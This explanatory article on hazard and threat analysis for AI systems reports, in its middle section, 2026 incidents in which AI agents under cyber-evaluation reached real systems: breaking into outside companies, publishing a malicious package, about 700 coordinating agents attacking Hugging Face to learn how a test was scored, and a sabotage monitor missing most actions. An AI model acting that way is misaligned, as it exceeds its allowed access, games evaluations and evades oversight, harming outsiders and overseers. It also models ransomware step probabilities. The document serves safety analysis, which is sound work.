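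One of the 50 hazards was that the chatbot could recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without the method. They then designed controls for three other hazards: poor personalisation, no central dashboard for monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. That choice is fine for an illustration, but a real team should start with the hazard that could kill a hiker. Unlike the risk models under the EU code of practice, STPA doesn't rank hazards by probability, so the team has to set priorities some other way. Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable.

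The control structure includes data scientists who monitor the language model and can change its version or its prompt. One unsafe command is to upgrade the model without proper analysis, perhaps because the data scientists trust the new version and don't check how it works with the database. Another is to act too late, because they have too much data to review and poor tools for reviewing it.

When Hong and colleagues looked for causes, they found that their own monitoring plan was naive. It included a dashboard, but nothing to make sure that anyone looked at it, spotted problems, or kept looking after too many false alarms. They added three requirements: automatic alerts, a procedure for finding and eliminating false alarms, and a named person who checks in with the operator every month. Listing attacks would probably not have revealed the risk that an employee stops reading alerts.

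### Starting from parts that break

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, the analyst writes down how it could fail, what the effect and cause would be, and how anyone would notice. Severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection each get a score from 1 to 10, and the analyst multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

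Suppose the calendar agent's mail server sometimes rejects messages. An analyst scores the fault 5 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 9 for detection, because nobody sees the rejection. The scores multiply to 90 out of a possible 1,000. FMEA handles this kind of fault well. It is harder to apply to the leaked appointment, since every tool worked. The analyst could record the leak as a failure of the language model, but would first have to think of what the model shouldn't write and to whom, and a list of parts helps little with that.

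In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a text-to-image system. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists, then analysed three stages of the system's development and use.

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe commands found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
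| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The two methods produced lists of similar length, and each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. Some entries appeared on both lists, such as a language filter that removes new English words and so could make the product worse for the social groups that coin them. Only the STPA list included the risks that the team responsible for ethics would give its filtering requirements to the product team too late, or that the product team would get no feedback from the filter on finished images. The analysts found these risks because they had put the teams in the diagram as controllers.

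The comparison has limits. The same researcher led both sets of analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. None of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues also present the lists as illustrations, so the matching totals don't show that the methods are equally thorough.

Researchers have since adapted both STPA and FMEA for AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) introduced PHASE, a version of STPA for AI systems, after practitioners said they liked starting from harms and mapping how a system works. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites the 2025 "ML FMEA" as an adaptation of FMEA for developing machine learning in safety-critical products.

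### Matching hazards to tests

An STPA ends with requirements and causes, and usually nobody tests whether the unsafe commands occur. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), however, attached tests to the hazards in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*. Working for the US Defense Department, they applied STPA to language models that look up documents before answering and reduced the results to six scenarios.

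Only two of the six involve somebody misusing the system. In the other four, an innocent question gets an unacceptable answer, nobody notices a poor answer, the user can't correct a poor answer, or the user relies on the system too much or too little. Charnetzki and Pomales recommend red teaming for both kinds of misuse and for unacceptable answers to innocent questions. They recommend tests with users for the remaining three, and for unnoticed poor answers they also recommend measuring answer quality.

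In the worked example, business analysts use the system to study competitors. The only scenario rated high for both technical risk and impact is a poor answer that nobody notices. A red team could attack the system for months without learning whether the analysts would notice the system's mistakes.

### An opponent who adapts

A rule about where data may go applies whatever the agent's reason for sending it. If a stranger used hidden instructions to tell the calendar agent to email them the user's medical appointments, the privacy rule would block that email as well as the accidental one. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, argue more generally that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so one fix may prevent both.

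An attacker, however, can study the rules and exploit them. The privacy rule protects an event's details from people who aren't attending it. If the tool for changing events can also add attendees, a hidden instruction could have the agent add the attacker to the appointment. The privacy rule would then no longer keep the details from the attacker, and the notification rule would require the agent to email the attacker. An analyst thinking only about mistakes would have little reason to consider this, because an agent is unlikely to add a stranger to a medical appointment by accident.

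Walsh and colleagues tested a security version of STPA against an opponent in a wargame. One team used it to defend a swarm of surveillance drones that a single person supervises through an AI agent. The other team had incomplete knowledge of the system and used a modified version of the method to plan attacks. The attackers proposed 21 attacks, and the defenders had anticipated 10 of them. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. The defenders had also overlooked one of the hazards the attackers had identified, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

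The defenders identified 10 of the 21 items on the attackers' list, a recall of 48%. The true figure is probably lower, because both teams thought the same way and could have missed the same things. The results also seem to be judgements made during the exercise. For one attack, the recorded outcome was that only practical red teaming could settle it.

### Checks against real failures

No published study seems to compare an STPA of an AI system with the failures the system later had. The closest evidence concerns ordinary software and comes from Google, which first used the method in 2020.

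*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) describes a 2021 outage caused by a program that reduces the computing quota of any Google service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a smaller quota, as designed. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody had set up a notification, and the change caused a significant outage when it took effect. The engineers had paid much more attention to the program's calculations than to the feedback it relied on. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this is common in the systems they analyse.

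Google also reports using STPA to predict outages, which is harder than explaining them afterwards. According to Thomas and colleagues, STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. In another case, engineers spent 26 hours analysing a design that was already approved and ready to ship, and found seven critical flaws. Google engineers said in a talk at SREcon (2025) that using the method on past incidents turned up further problems.

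These are good results for a few days' work, and the predicted flaws that later caused outages were real. But Google hasn't published how many of the predicted failures never happened, or how many outages the analysts failed to predict, so we can't calculate precision or recall. The cases also come from people who promote the method inside the company. Once engineers fix a flaw, nobody can observe whether it would have caused an outage. Rismani and colleagues also had difficulty checking predictions of failures that hadn't occurred yet, and could only compare their findings with published research.

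Researchers could properly test hazard analysis on AI agents by having analysts work from a design document and then comparing the hazards they list with a record of faults. They would need a record like *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which classifies faults by type, symptom and root cause. They would also have to control for the quality of the analysis. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe auditing a government-funded STPA of an important information system. The analysis had disappointed its sponsor even though the people doing it were very talented.

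It is also uncertain how well the method carries over to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) asks whether STPA needs to change for systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written procedure. Engineers could inspect the quota program's formula, but nobody can tell from the calendar agent's design when it will mention a medical appointment. The paper also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to assume that a system that passes it is safe.

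## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test: when an assumption is false

An analyst who reads in a design that a machine has no internet connection has no reason to list what could happen over one. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested how well their models could hack. Both companies wrongly assumed that the models couldn't reach any real target, and the models broke into other organisations' systems.

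That assumption was important because both companies had turned off the safeguards that stop customers from using the models to hack. They did this to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that turning them off is safe only if the test is properly contained.

### A connection nobody knew about

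Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up organisation's computer and retrieve a piece of secret information. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours,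 and broke into a stranger's system while looking for it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. The model then got into another organisation's machine.

The assumption was written down in the prompt, but it was presented to the model as a fact, and apparently nobody had checked it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, so the two companies may never have agreed on who would make sure the connection was closed. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but neither company noticed the open connection until late July, when OpenAI disclosed its own incident and Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in response.

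The false statement also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated. In July, Anthropic took this reasoning at face value and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions). By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time.

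A monitor that relies on a model's account of its surroundings is a poor safeguard when that account is wrong. Anthropic later ran a monitor for sabotage and reckless behaviour on the record of the exercise. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

### A shared service and 1,200 agents

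OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but they could all get software packages from a shared internal service. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents left each other messages through the service. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

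OpenAI had assumed that the package service wouldn't connect the agents to each other or to the internet. METR points out that the service isn't designed to keep its users apart, so the agents were never properly isolated from each other. The agents reached the internet through flaws in the service that OpenAI hadn't known about.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a series of warnings from before the attack.

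| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that somebody has gained administrator-level control of the service |
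| 7 July | Tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |

Some people at OpenAI therefore had evidence by the end of May that the assumption was false. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, or how significant it was, when the tests resumed in July. A written list of assumptions might have helped, because anyone who saw an agent on the internet could have looked up which tests relied on agents being unable to reach it. This is speculation, and the list would have helped only if people had read it.

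### Exercises without a solution

Both companies also assumed that their exercises could be solved. An impossible exercise normally just wastes time, but these models kept looking for other ways to finish.

No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. At Anthropic, two of the four models had lost their targets. Anthropic later replayed the research model's exercise, adding only an approved command for abandoning a broken task. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

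A hazard analysis might have caught this even if nobody had thought about hacking, because it checks for missing commands, and in these two incidents the command to stop was missing or broken.

### Who was on the list of threats

Neither company describes a threat model written for these tests before the incidents, so we have to infer from their controls what they were worried about. METR's investigation can't settle this, because it didn't cover OpenAI's earlier incidents or OpenAI's response.

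OpenAI says its controls are meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, block prohibited destinations and track a model's network actions, so it already treated the model as a possible source of trouble. It seems to have missed the possibility of many agents working together. It now tells other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that attackers have limited attention and coordinate poorly.

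Anthropic had listed its own models as a threat only in some places. It had been using them since early 2026 to search for weaknesses in its sandboxes. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that its security work missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Its July account suggests that evaluations were missed because an exercise containing only fictional companies may appear low-risk. An analyst who starts from the owner's assets, as in MATRA, could easily reach the same conclusion, because the test machines held nothing worth stealing. The victims were outsiders, as the gym was in the OpenClaw case.

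The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which the industry group wrote with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends treating every AI agent as a privileged insider with limits on its access. This category is useful because companies already plan for employees who misuse legitimate access, but it can mislead an analyst who looks for a motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face only as a way to pass a test. An analyst should therefore list a model under test as a possible attacker based on what it can do and reach, even without a plausible reason for it to attack anyone.

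Describing the threat as a model "escaping" might also lead a team to concentrate on stopping models from copying themselves to other computers, which would not have prevented either company's incidents. *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, a post on Shostack's website, objects to the description because OpenAI's model stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands elsewhere.

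### What a diagram would have shown

A data-flow diagram of Anthropic's exercises would probably not have helped. The intended design had no internet connection, so an analyst working from it would have drawn no arrow to the internet, and the diagram would have been wrong in the same way as the prompt. A missing arrow implies that there is no connection, but people rarely think to check that.

A diagram of OpenAI's system would have been more useful, because the package service was part of the design. An analyst would have drawn a line from the sandbox to the service and asked where the service got its packages. The diagram would have shown that a single program stood between a hacking test and much of the outside world, though it couldn't have revealed the unknown flaws.

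Whether it would have shown the agents' messages depends on how the analyst drew the agents. Hernan and colleagues advise merging similar elements, and thousands of identical sandboxes are an obvious case for that. But a diagram with one circle for all the agents cannot show a message from one agent to another. With two circles, both connected to the same service, the analyst would at least have had to ask whether one agent could write something that the other could read.

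### Whether a test would have found it sooner

A check before the tests would almost certainly have found Anthropic's internet connection. Anthropic says that checking every internet access path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The check would have required care, because the research model could reach the internet only through its target machines. A tester who tried to load a web page from the model's own machine might have concluded that the exercise had no internet access.

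Testing OpenAI's package service would have been less conclusive. OpenAI found and fixed one way of misusing it in early July, and agents got out another way within days. A red team could likewise have reported one flaw and seen it fixed while others remained. But finding even one flaw would have shown that the service was too weak to be the main barrier.

Anthropic could also have tested how its models behave when isolation fails. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. After the incidents it built one, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, a rate that would have been hard to miss before release. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates do not estimate how often the models would attack real systems, because the exercise pushes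 them towards bad behaviour and models that call it a simulation are correct.

All of this looks easier in hindsight than it was. Anthropic designed that exercise after learning what had gone wrong, and in January it would have been one of countless situations somebody might have tested. A test can also miss the problem it was built to find, as when none of Anthropic's current models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified replica of OpenAI's incident. But the isolation was worth checking whatever anyone expected the models to do, because both companies had turned off other safeguards because they relied on it. By July, OpenAI also had a warning, since its own agents had reached the internet in May.

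### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Before each test, the company running it must verify that the environment is isolated. It should also confirm that the exercise has a solution and have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic now wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This is a sensible change because the new instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, which would make the old statement false.

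An instruction is still only a partial safeguard. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 exercise with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original exercise ran to almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction given at the start might have had little effect by the end.

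In October, after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). OpenAI assumed that any one part of its test environment may fail, so it rebuilt the environment with separate barriers around the sandbox and the wider network. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI ran its frontier training without live internet access and used its strongest models to test the containment continually.

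OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if true, this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next attack, because OpenAI built it after studying this one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

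### Whether the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

In US negligence law, a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen, because courts usually ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that general kind. Many security engineers would have predicted that a model told to hack, with its safeguards off, might attack a real system if the isolation failed, though hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. A court is more likely to find the harm foreseeable if it describes it in the more general way.

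OpenAI's technical report, published before the suit, includes points that help both sides. In it, OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and emphasises that the flaws in the package service were previously unknown. The company also lists the warnings from May onwards and concedes that some "could have triggered an earlier response". The warnings seem to be California's best evidence, because they don't depend on what a hypothetical reasonable developer would have thought.

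Security experts disagree about how new the attack was. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* summarises a panel at which Joshua Wright, who teaches at SANS, said none of the techniques were novel. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance thought the swarming was novel. Wright's view supports California's position, since developers can be expected to plan for familiar techniques, while Mogull's gives OpenAI some support. Another panellist, Ciaran Martin, said the model did what it was told and should not have been able to do it, which makes the incident a failure of testing and containment.

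A written threat model could help either side in such a case. If a developer had listed "agents misuse the package service to reach the internet" and recorded its checks, the entry would show that it took care, even if the checks missed a flaw. If the developer had instead accepted the risk to avoid delaying a test, the same entry would show that it knew about the danger. A developer may accept a risk, but only for a reason it could defend to the people who might be harmed. If the developer had left the entry out because of an assumption, the dispute would be about whether the assumption was reasonable and when anyone last checked it.

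Lawyers may therefore advise teams to write less down. The Cloud Security Alliance lists legal discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other, as an unresolved question about autonomous agents. But a harm can be foreseeable even if the developer kept no threat model, because a court can still ask what a reasonable developer would have expected. Keeping no threat model also wouldn't have hidden much in OpenAI's case, since alerts and incident records showed what staff had seen. A developer that checks its assumptions and keeps dated records of the checks has more to gain from its records than one that only writes the assumptions down.

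## Catastrophic misuse: risk models under the EU code of practice

A developer has to build a risk model to judge whether its AI model would help criminals black out a region or make a biological weapon. This means working out the steps that would lead to the harm, estimating how likely and how damaging each one is, and testing whatever it safely can. Anthropic and OpenAI learned how weak their test environments were when models got out of them, but a developer can't learn about these harms in the same way, because nobody can allow that experiment and there may be no past case to study.

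The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly the large-scale harms that those models' unusual capabilities make possible. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance, and its Safety and Security chapter covers these risks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, note that risk modelling is often called threat modelling. They use "risk modelling" instead "because the term 'threat modelling' has a specific meaning in cybersecurity".

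### What signatories promise

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online in a copy hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; people losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories then follow a series of measures to reach a decision on each risk.

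| Measure | Official wording | What it means for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model" | Put cyberattacks on the list |
| 2.2 | "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" | Describe who attacks whom, and how |
| 3.1 | "gather model-independent information relevant to the systemic risk" | Study past attacks and consult experts |
| 3.2 | "conduct at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" | Test how well the model can hack |
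| 3.3 | "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" | Trace the steps from the model to the damage |
| 3.4 | "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk" | Say how likely the damage is, and how large |
| 4.1 | "determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | Compare the result with limits set in advance |

No measure in the code names a method of risk modelling. An estimate can be a range of percentages multiplied by a range of euros, or a single word such as "moderate", much like the ratings in the OpenClaw case. The limits in Measure 4.1 must refer to what the model can do and may also refer to risk estimates. A signatory could therefore sum up the risk in one word and base its decision on test scores.

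Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argue that developers already rely too much on such limits. A typical company policy lists safeguards that apply once a model passes a certain test. Nobody has measured the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

Signatories must also tell the regulator which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification for releasing a model. Outsiders may never see these conditions, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

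### Who has signed, and who checks

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

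The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

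The Office is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people, whereas the experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. With so few staff, the Office will depend heavily on the developers' own analyses, so it matters whether an outsider can follow them.

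### Four numbers multiplied together

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk group SaferAI, published risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and each comes down to four quantities:

damage per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

Here is an invented example. Ten criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and a success does $2 million of damage:

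10 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $4 million

Now suppose the groups get help from an AI model, which lets each of them make six attempts and raises the success rate to 8%:

10 × 6 × 0.08 × $2 million = $9.6 million

The two changes look modest, but together they multiply the damage by 2.4. Murray and colleagues divide such an increase between its causes by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. By that method, the extra attempts account for 46% of this increase and the better success rate for 54%.

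### Splitting the attack into steps

The researchers worked through one of the nine cases in most detail. In it, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into companies with $10–50 million in revenue through a known flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies each company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The researchers divided the attack into steps using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the tactics hackers use, and estimated how often each step succeeds without AI.

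| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running the gang's own programs there | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Reaching the company's other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | About 30% |

Each figure assumes that the steps before it have succeeded, so they can be multiplied. The chance of getting as far as encrypted data is

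0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.11

and with 30% of victims paying, about 3% of attempts end in a ransom. This leaves out any step with a baseline of 85% or more, because the researchers didn't ask experts about those.

They considered attack trees like Schneier's but decided against them. A tree describes one network, while this gang might attack any of thousands of companies, and a detailed tree would need more estimates than experts could supply. The drawback of the simpler chain is that every step either succeeds or fails, so it can't represent a gang that encrypts half the machines, or one that gets in but leaves traces that help the defenders later.

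The number of gangs depends on a chain of assumptions. From reports on the ransomware business, the researchers assumed that about 700 gangs rent their tools from larger criminal groups. They then assumed that roughly 200 of these are the right size, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten gangs. The second 40% is particularly doubtful. Other sources the researchers quote report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, but they chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. Using 80% would have doubled the number of gangs.

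A calculation from staff time gave a realistic ceiling of 150 attempts per gang a year, while past attacks suggested 350. The researchers settled on 200. They acknowledge the uncertainty and give ranges of 1 to 40 gangs and 75 to 500 attempts per gang. Multiplying the two ranges gives between 75 and 20,000 attacks a year.

### From a test score to an estimate

To estimate how AI changes these figures, the researchers linked them to measurable scores on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark measures ransomware risk directly, so people have to judge how the scores relate to it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which describes an earlier version of this approach, defends it on the grounds that many AI risks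 have no precedent and that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers showed them benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts imagined a gang whose AI could do that task and everything easier, then estimated a quantity such as the gang's chance of gaining administrator rights. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Each expert made 50 of these sets of estimates, covering ten quantities with five tasks for each. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

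The researchers still had to decide which task represents a real AI model, and this step is crude. The best agent they knew of on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 in difficulty. They added up the ranks:

3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would take the total past 113, so they treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones. Under their rule, they then had to use the hardest task below that level that the experts had considered. They used a task that is ranked 13th in their explanation but 16th in their table. If 16th is right, they should have used the task ranked 3rd.

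These scores date from October 2025. The researchers also estimated the risk from an AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. After a year of rapid progress, those estimates are probably closer to the current risk.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The simplest way to combine the experts' answers is to average them for each quantity and multiply the averages. This can give the wrong result when the same expert gives high answers throughout. In the invented example, suppose one expert expects six attempts and an 8% success rate, and another expects twelve attempts and 16%. They predict $9.6 million and $38.4 million, which average $24 million. Averaging their inputs first gives nine attempts and 12%, or $21.6 million.

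Murray and colleagues avoid this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each time, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies them. The results form a distribution that shows how often each amount of damage came up. For the two experts above, it would have humps near $10 million and $38 million, which would show that neither expert believes the average of $24 million.

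### How far the experts disagreed

The nine experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, than on probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Some of this is to be expected because a probability, unlike a number of gangs, can't exceed 100%.

The experts' reasons are more informative than the spread of their estimates. Some expected AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that a lack of money or reputation keeps people out, not a lack of technical skill. They pointed out that one ransomware operation demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from anyone who wanted to join, and that victims are more likely to take a known gang seriously. Experts also disagreed about whether gangs would want to attack more often, since that could attract the police. One of the widest disagreements was about ransom payments,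 and nobody could say whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating them.

The researchers then checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as perhaps they should if they know that most colleagues disagree. On a scale where 1 means they always did, scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were evidently as confident when the others disagreed with them as when everybody agreed. One expert also estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

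### AI models as substitute experts

Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine cases. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them while playing five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

In the ransomware case, where a comparison was possible, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten.

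In seven of the nine cases, the models show that AI at the level of late 2025 raises the risk. In the other two, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies, it lowers the risk. The AI's explanation was that current tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from the ranges. The formula they use for the average of an uncertain quantity is

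average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an illustrative example, a baseline estimate of 1 to 40 gangs, with 10 most likely, gives an average of 13.5. If another estimator also thinks 10 is most likely but gives a range of 8 to 12, the average is 10, about a quarter lower. If the averages of all four quantities fell by this proportion, the predicted damage would fall by 70%.

### What the model needs from tests

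The risk model identifies what has to be measured, and other methods have to supply the numbers.

| What the model needs | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| Number of gangs and attempts | Police and security companies' records |
| Chance of success at a step, with and without AI | Trials with human participants |
| Chance that attackers get past an AI model's safeguards | Red teaming |
| Damage per success | Records of ransoms and recovery costs |

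In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the AI model and others without it. Suppose 50 volunteers try one step of an attack on a practice network with the model's help and 16 succeed, while 10 of another 50 succeed without it. The success rate is 1.6 times as high with the model. If the chances of success at the other steps stay the same, the chance that the whole attack succeeds also rises by a factor of 1.6, from 5% to 8% in the invented example. But in a trial this small, the difference of 12 percentage points between the groups has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the model might not have helped at all.

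Murray and colleagues prefer such trials to expert estimates where trials are possible. But they point out that trials are expensive, that nobody can run a realistic one on state espionage, and that a trial can only measure a model that already exists.

Red teaming fills a different gap. All nine risk models assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, because criminals can modify downloadable models and have repeatedly got around the safeguards of others. Suppose a red team's results suggested that only a quarter of the gangs in the invented example could get past a developer's safeguards. The added damage would shrink to a quarter:

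$4 million + 0.25 × ($9.6 million − $4 million) = $5.4 million

Here the developer can use the risk model to estimate how far improving the safeguards would reduce the risk, which a pass mark on a test can't show. The code also connects risk modelling to testing. Testers have to get at least as much out of the AI model as the attackers in the scenario could, and they have to try to defeat the safeguards to see how well they hold.

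A risk model can also expose a missing test. Among the nine cases, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the risk most for phishing by amateurs. Yet phishing depends largely on writing persuasive messages, which neither benchmark measures, as the researchers acknowledge. They would learn more about this case from a trial that compared how many people fall for messages written with and without AI than from another hacking benchmark.

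### Guesses that look exact

The main objection is that a figure such as $9.6 million looks like a measurement but is several guesses multiplied together, so a company or regulator might quote the total and forget the ranges. The nuclear precedent only partly answers this objection, because engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and pumps, unlike attackers, don't adapt to better safeguards.

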